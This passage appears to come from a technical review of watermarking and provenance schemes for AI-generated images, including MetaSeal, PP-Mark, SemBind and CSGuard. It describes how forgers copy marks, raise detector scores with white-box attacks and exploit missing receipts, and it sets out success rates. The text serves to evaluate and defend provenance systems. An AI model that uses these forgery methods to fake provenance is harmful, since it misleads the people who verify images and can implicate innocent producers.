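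Zhou and colleagues tested a forger who takes a genuine QR code and tries to embed it in a picture with similar content. In their strongest test, the forger trained a substitute network on all the original training data and used it to embed the code. The real network then recovered an unreadable code. They show this as an example and give no success rate.

These tests assume that the forger doesn't have the real network's weights. That assumption conflicts with public verification because the network is invertible, so the weights that extract a code can also embed one. If the provider publishes the weights so that anyone can check images, forgers can use them to copy codes. If it keeps them on a server, anyone can check the signature, but only the provider can extract it.

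MetaSeal's attribution also fails under fairly ordinary editing. Verification remained stable for JPEG quality settings above 84 and for slight blurring, but brightening an image by more than 10% interfered with it. Edits to more than a tenth of the pixels often made the code unreadable. Zhou and colleagues intend some of this fragility, since damage to the code shows where someone has altered the picture. But a verifier can't tell from the damage whether a forger altered the photograph or a newspaper cropped and compressed it.

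### Proving that the mark follows from a key

Ko and Kim propose PP-Mark, a scheme that combines a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse or reproduce from different data.

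1. The producer hashes the prompt, random seed, model name and image size, then hashes the result together with a secret key. The output is a public number called the binding.
2. The binding selects 1,000 positions in the starting noise and determines whether the value at each should be pushed up or down.
3. The detector runs the diffusion model backwards and computes a score for how well the recovered noise matches these directions.
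4. The producer issues a receipt containing the proof. It shows that the producer knows a key that fits the binding and has committed to a list of noise values, and that the values at 32 of the 1,000 positions follow the rule. The choice of these positions depends on a hash of the finished image's pixels.

The score alone doesn't stop a white-box attacker. Ko and Kim tested the score against the same attack that forged six other watermarks every time. On images of the size Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces, the attack pushed the score over the threshold in 76% of attempts, after 17 steps on average. No forgery passed when the verifier also required a receipt.

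The 76% reflects a low threshold. An image passed with a score of 2.47, while genuine images averaged 25.7 and none of the 100 tested scored below 17.4. A forger therefore needed less than a tenth of the average genuine score. A stricter threshold would make forgery harder, but it would also reject more genuine images that had been compressed or cropped.

On the larger model SDXL, the same attack forged only 11% of images, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Most of the attacks ran for all 150 steps, yet the altered images had an average PSNR of 85.6 dB, which is equivalent to changing about 140 of an image's 3.1 million values by the full two grey levels. Ko and Kim explain that the gradient was sparse, so most pixels did not change. A gradient that vanishes on almost every pixel is a common sign of gradient masking, so a better attack might succeed much more often.

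No attempt succeeded against score plus proof because the receipt contains a hash of the exact pixels. Any perturbation invalidates the receipt, and the attack does not try to forge a new one. A plain signature on the image's hash would also have stopped every attempt, and Ko and Kim say it is simpler and preferable when the verifier trusts the signer.

The proof is meant for verifiers who don't trust the signer. In one test, an authorised signer vouched for 100 images that had no watermark. The plain signatures were valid for all 100, but none of the images passed PP-Mark. In another test, an attacker with the signing key but not the secret watermark key tried 10,000 random bindings per image and kept the one with the highest score. This attack always passed a check that combined the signature and the score, but it couldn't produce a valid PP-Mark receipt.

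A dishonest producer with the watermark key can still get around this defence. The proof checks the committed noise values, but it doesn't check that the model generated the picture from them. Only the score links the picture to those values, and a white-box attack can raise the score. The producer could therefore alter an outside photograph until its score passes the threshold, then issue a valid receipt for it. This would let producers make false claims about their own output, but not frame other producers, whose keys they lack.

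### Edited images and copied marks

The receipt's strictness is a problem when someone edits an image legitimately. When Ko and Kim compressed 100 images to a JPEG quality of 25, none of the plain signatures remained valid, and a PP-Mark receipt would fail for the same reason. The score still detected 94 of the marks, and 87 after a crop to 75% of the picture followed by resizing.

Ko and Kim recommend the score for images in general circulation and the receipt for cases such as legal evidence, where the original file survives. A forger can then push a photograph over the score threshold, publish it without a receipt and explain the receipt's absence by claiming that the photograph is an edited copy. The verifier has only the score, which the white-box attack raised above the threshold in 76% of cases. The producer could issue new receipts for edited versions, but only for those it sees and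 approves.

Copying a mark to another picture also defeats the receipt check, since the new picture has a different hash. It is less clear whether copying defeats the score. Ko and Kim report that fewer than 1% of copied marks passed PP-Mark's score on Stable Diffusion 2.1. But those marks came from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images, which PP-Mark's detector would not be expected to accept. The relevant test would copy a PP-Mark watermark. Because that mark is also in the starting noise, the method that copied Gaussian Shading marks in every trial may work on it too.

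The receipt is also slow to produce and takes up a lot of storage. An earlier version took 49 seconds on a high-end graphics processor and filled 41 megabytes. The latest version fills 2.8 megabytes and is projected to take 17 seconds. Like other provenance metadata, the receipt has to travel with the image or sit in a database, and an image that loses its receipt is treated as unverified. If the secret key leaks, anyone who obtains it can issue valid receipts in the producer's name until the producer revokes the key.

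### Marks that fit only one meaning

Training a decoder on copied marks labelled as false could teach it to reject marks taken from other pictures. But the check that a mark matches its picture would then be another network output, which a white-box attacker could manipulate like the others. *SemBind* takes a related approach against forgers without white-box access, and keeps secret the network that compares the mark and the picture.

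Before making a watermarked image, the provider generates an ordinary one from the same prompt. A secret network called the semantic masker turns this image into 1,024 bits that describe its meaning. Images from the same prompt should give nearly the same bits, while images from different prompts should differ in about half of them. The provider expands the bits into a list of plus and minus signs, shuffles it with a secret key and multiplies the watermarked starting noise by these signs.

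To read the mark, the provider recomputes the signs from the image being checked and multiplies the recovered noise by them. If the image's meaning is the same, the two multiplications cancel and the mark reappears. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture of something else, about half the signs are wrong and the payload turns into near-random bits.

*SemBind* tests this on four watermarks against the attacks that copy starting noise into an altered photograph or a newly generated picture. Without the masker, detectors accepted all the altered photographs and 84% to 100% of the new pictures. The next table gives the acceptance rates with the masker, at a theoretical false-positive rate of one in a million. The attacker used the provider's own diffusion model. The original images came from two collections of prompts, SDP (prompts written for Stable Diffusion) and COCO (everyday captions).

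| Watermark | Share of noise masked | Altered photograph, SDP | Altered photograph, COCO | New picture, SDP | New picture, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 2% | 8% | 54% | 14% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 7% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| PRC | 50% | 25% | 27% | 51% | 50% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 50% | 49% | 59% | 43% | 25% |

The strongest attack still succeeded 60% of the time, which is far too often for a system that people might use to accuse someone. The masker's training probably explains much of the difference between the two collections, since COCO supplied 88% of the training data. Images with different COCO prompts differed in an average of 509 of the 1,024 bits, almost exactly half, but images with different SDP prompts differed in only 429. A better-trained masker might therefore close part of the gap.

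The masker makes genuine watermarks slightly more fragile. On SDP prompts, the average detection rate after common distortions fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for Gaussian Shading and from 99.5% to 94.0% for PRC. The provider also has to generate every picture twice.

Attackers can't easily reproduce the masker. Among five maskers trained on the same data with different random seeds, any two disagreed on about half their bits. However, pasting a shrunken copy of one picture onto another moved the second picture's bits steadily closer to the first's as the copy grew. The principle also has a weakness, because the masker is designed to tolerate small changes in meaning. A forger who keeps the scene and changes one damaging detail, such as a face or a sign, may need no special attack.

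### Binding the mark to a secret matrix

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, bind the mark to a secret matrix A instead of the picture's meaning. Their scheme adds a constraint to Gaussian Shading. As a diffusion model removes noise, it repeatedly estimates the finished latent z. From a chosen step onwards, CSGuard replaces each estimate with

z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A and y is the value of Az at the chosen step. The result is the point closest to z that satisfies Az′ = y. The verifier applies a similar constraint when running the process backwards. A forger without A should follow a different path and recover the wrong starting noise.

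When forgers generated new pictures from the recovered noise, 28% passed the detector, compared with 100% under ordinary Gaussian Shading. The decoder read 70% of the payload correctly from the forgeries and 96% from genuine images. Every success rate in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used 32 images. If so, nine forgeries passed, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

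Lai and colleagues also gave the forger an approximate copy of the matrix. Even when the copy had a similarity of 0.96 to the real matrix, the success rate rose only to 37.5%, an increase of three images out of 32. They present this as evidence that only the exact matrix is useful, but they also concede that CSGuard is vulnerable when the attacker uses the same diffusion model as the provider. Much of the protection may therefore come from the mismatch between the two models, which an attacker can eliminate if the provider's model is publicly available.

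A stronger constraint prevents nearly all forgeries but also makes genuine marks undetectable. As Lai and colleagues applied it over a larger share of the generation process, the forgery rate fell from 94% to nearly zero, but detection of genuine marks fell from 100% to zero. The 28% result comes from a setting between these extremes.

### Secret detectors and limited queries

SemBind and CSGuard both need a secret to read the watermark, so the public can't run their detectors independently. As Ko and Kim point out, everyone then has to trust the operator. A provider that offers detection online has to decide how much each result reveals and how many queries a customer may make.

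A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker less information than a score. The number of queries also matters, and defenders can easily test too few. Ko and Kim attacked PP-Mark's score without gradients for up to 150 steps. Only about 1% of the attempts succeeded, and the attack ruined the images, leaving their PSNR below 7 dB. But the score-based attack on Inception v3 described earlier needed a median of 11,550 queries, so a 150-step test is weak evidence of what a forger could do with many more queries.

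Query limits work better alongside smoothing. For a given number of queries, the attack by Jiang and colleagues changed the image more when the detector was smoothed, so a forger would need more queries to reach the same image quality. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch a search of 20,000 queries over 200 days, if the service can stop the forger from opening more accounts.
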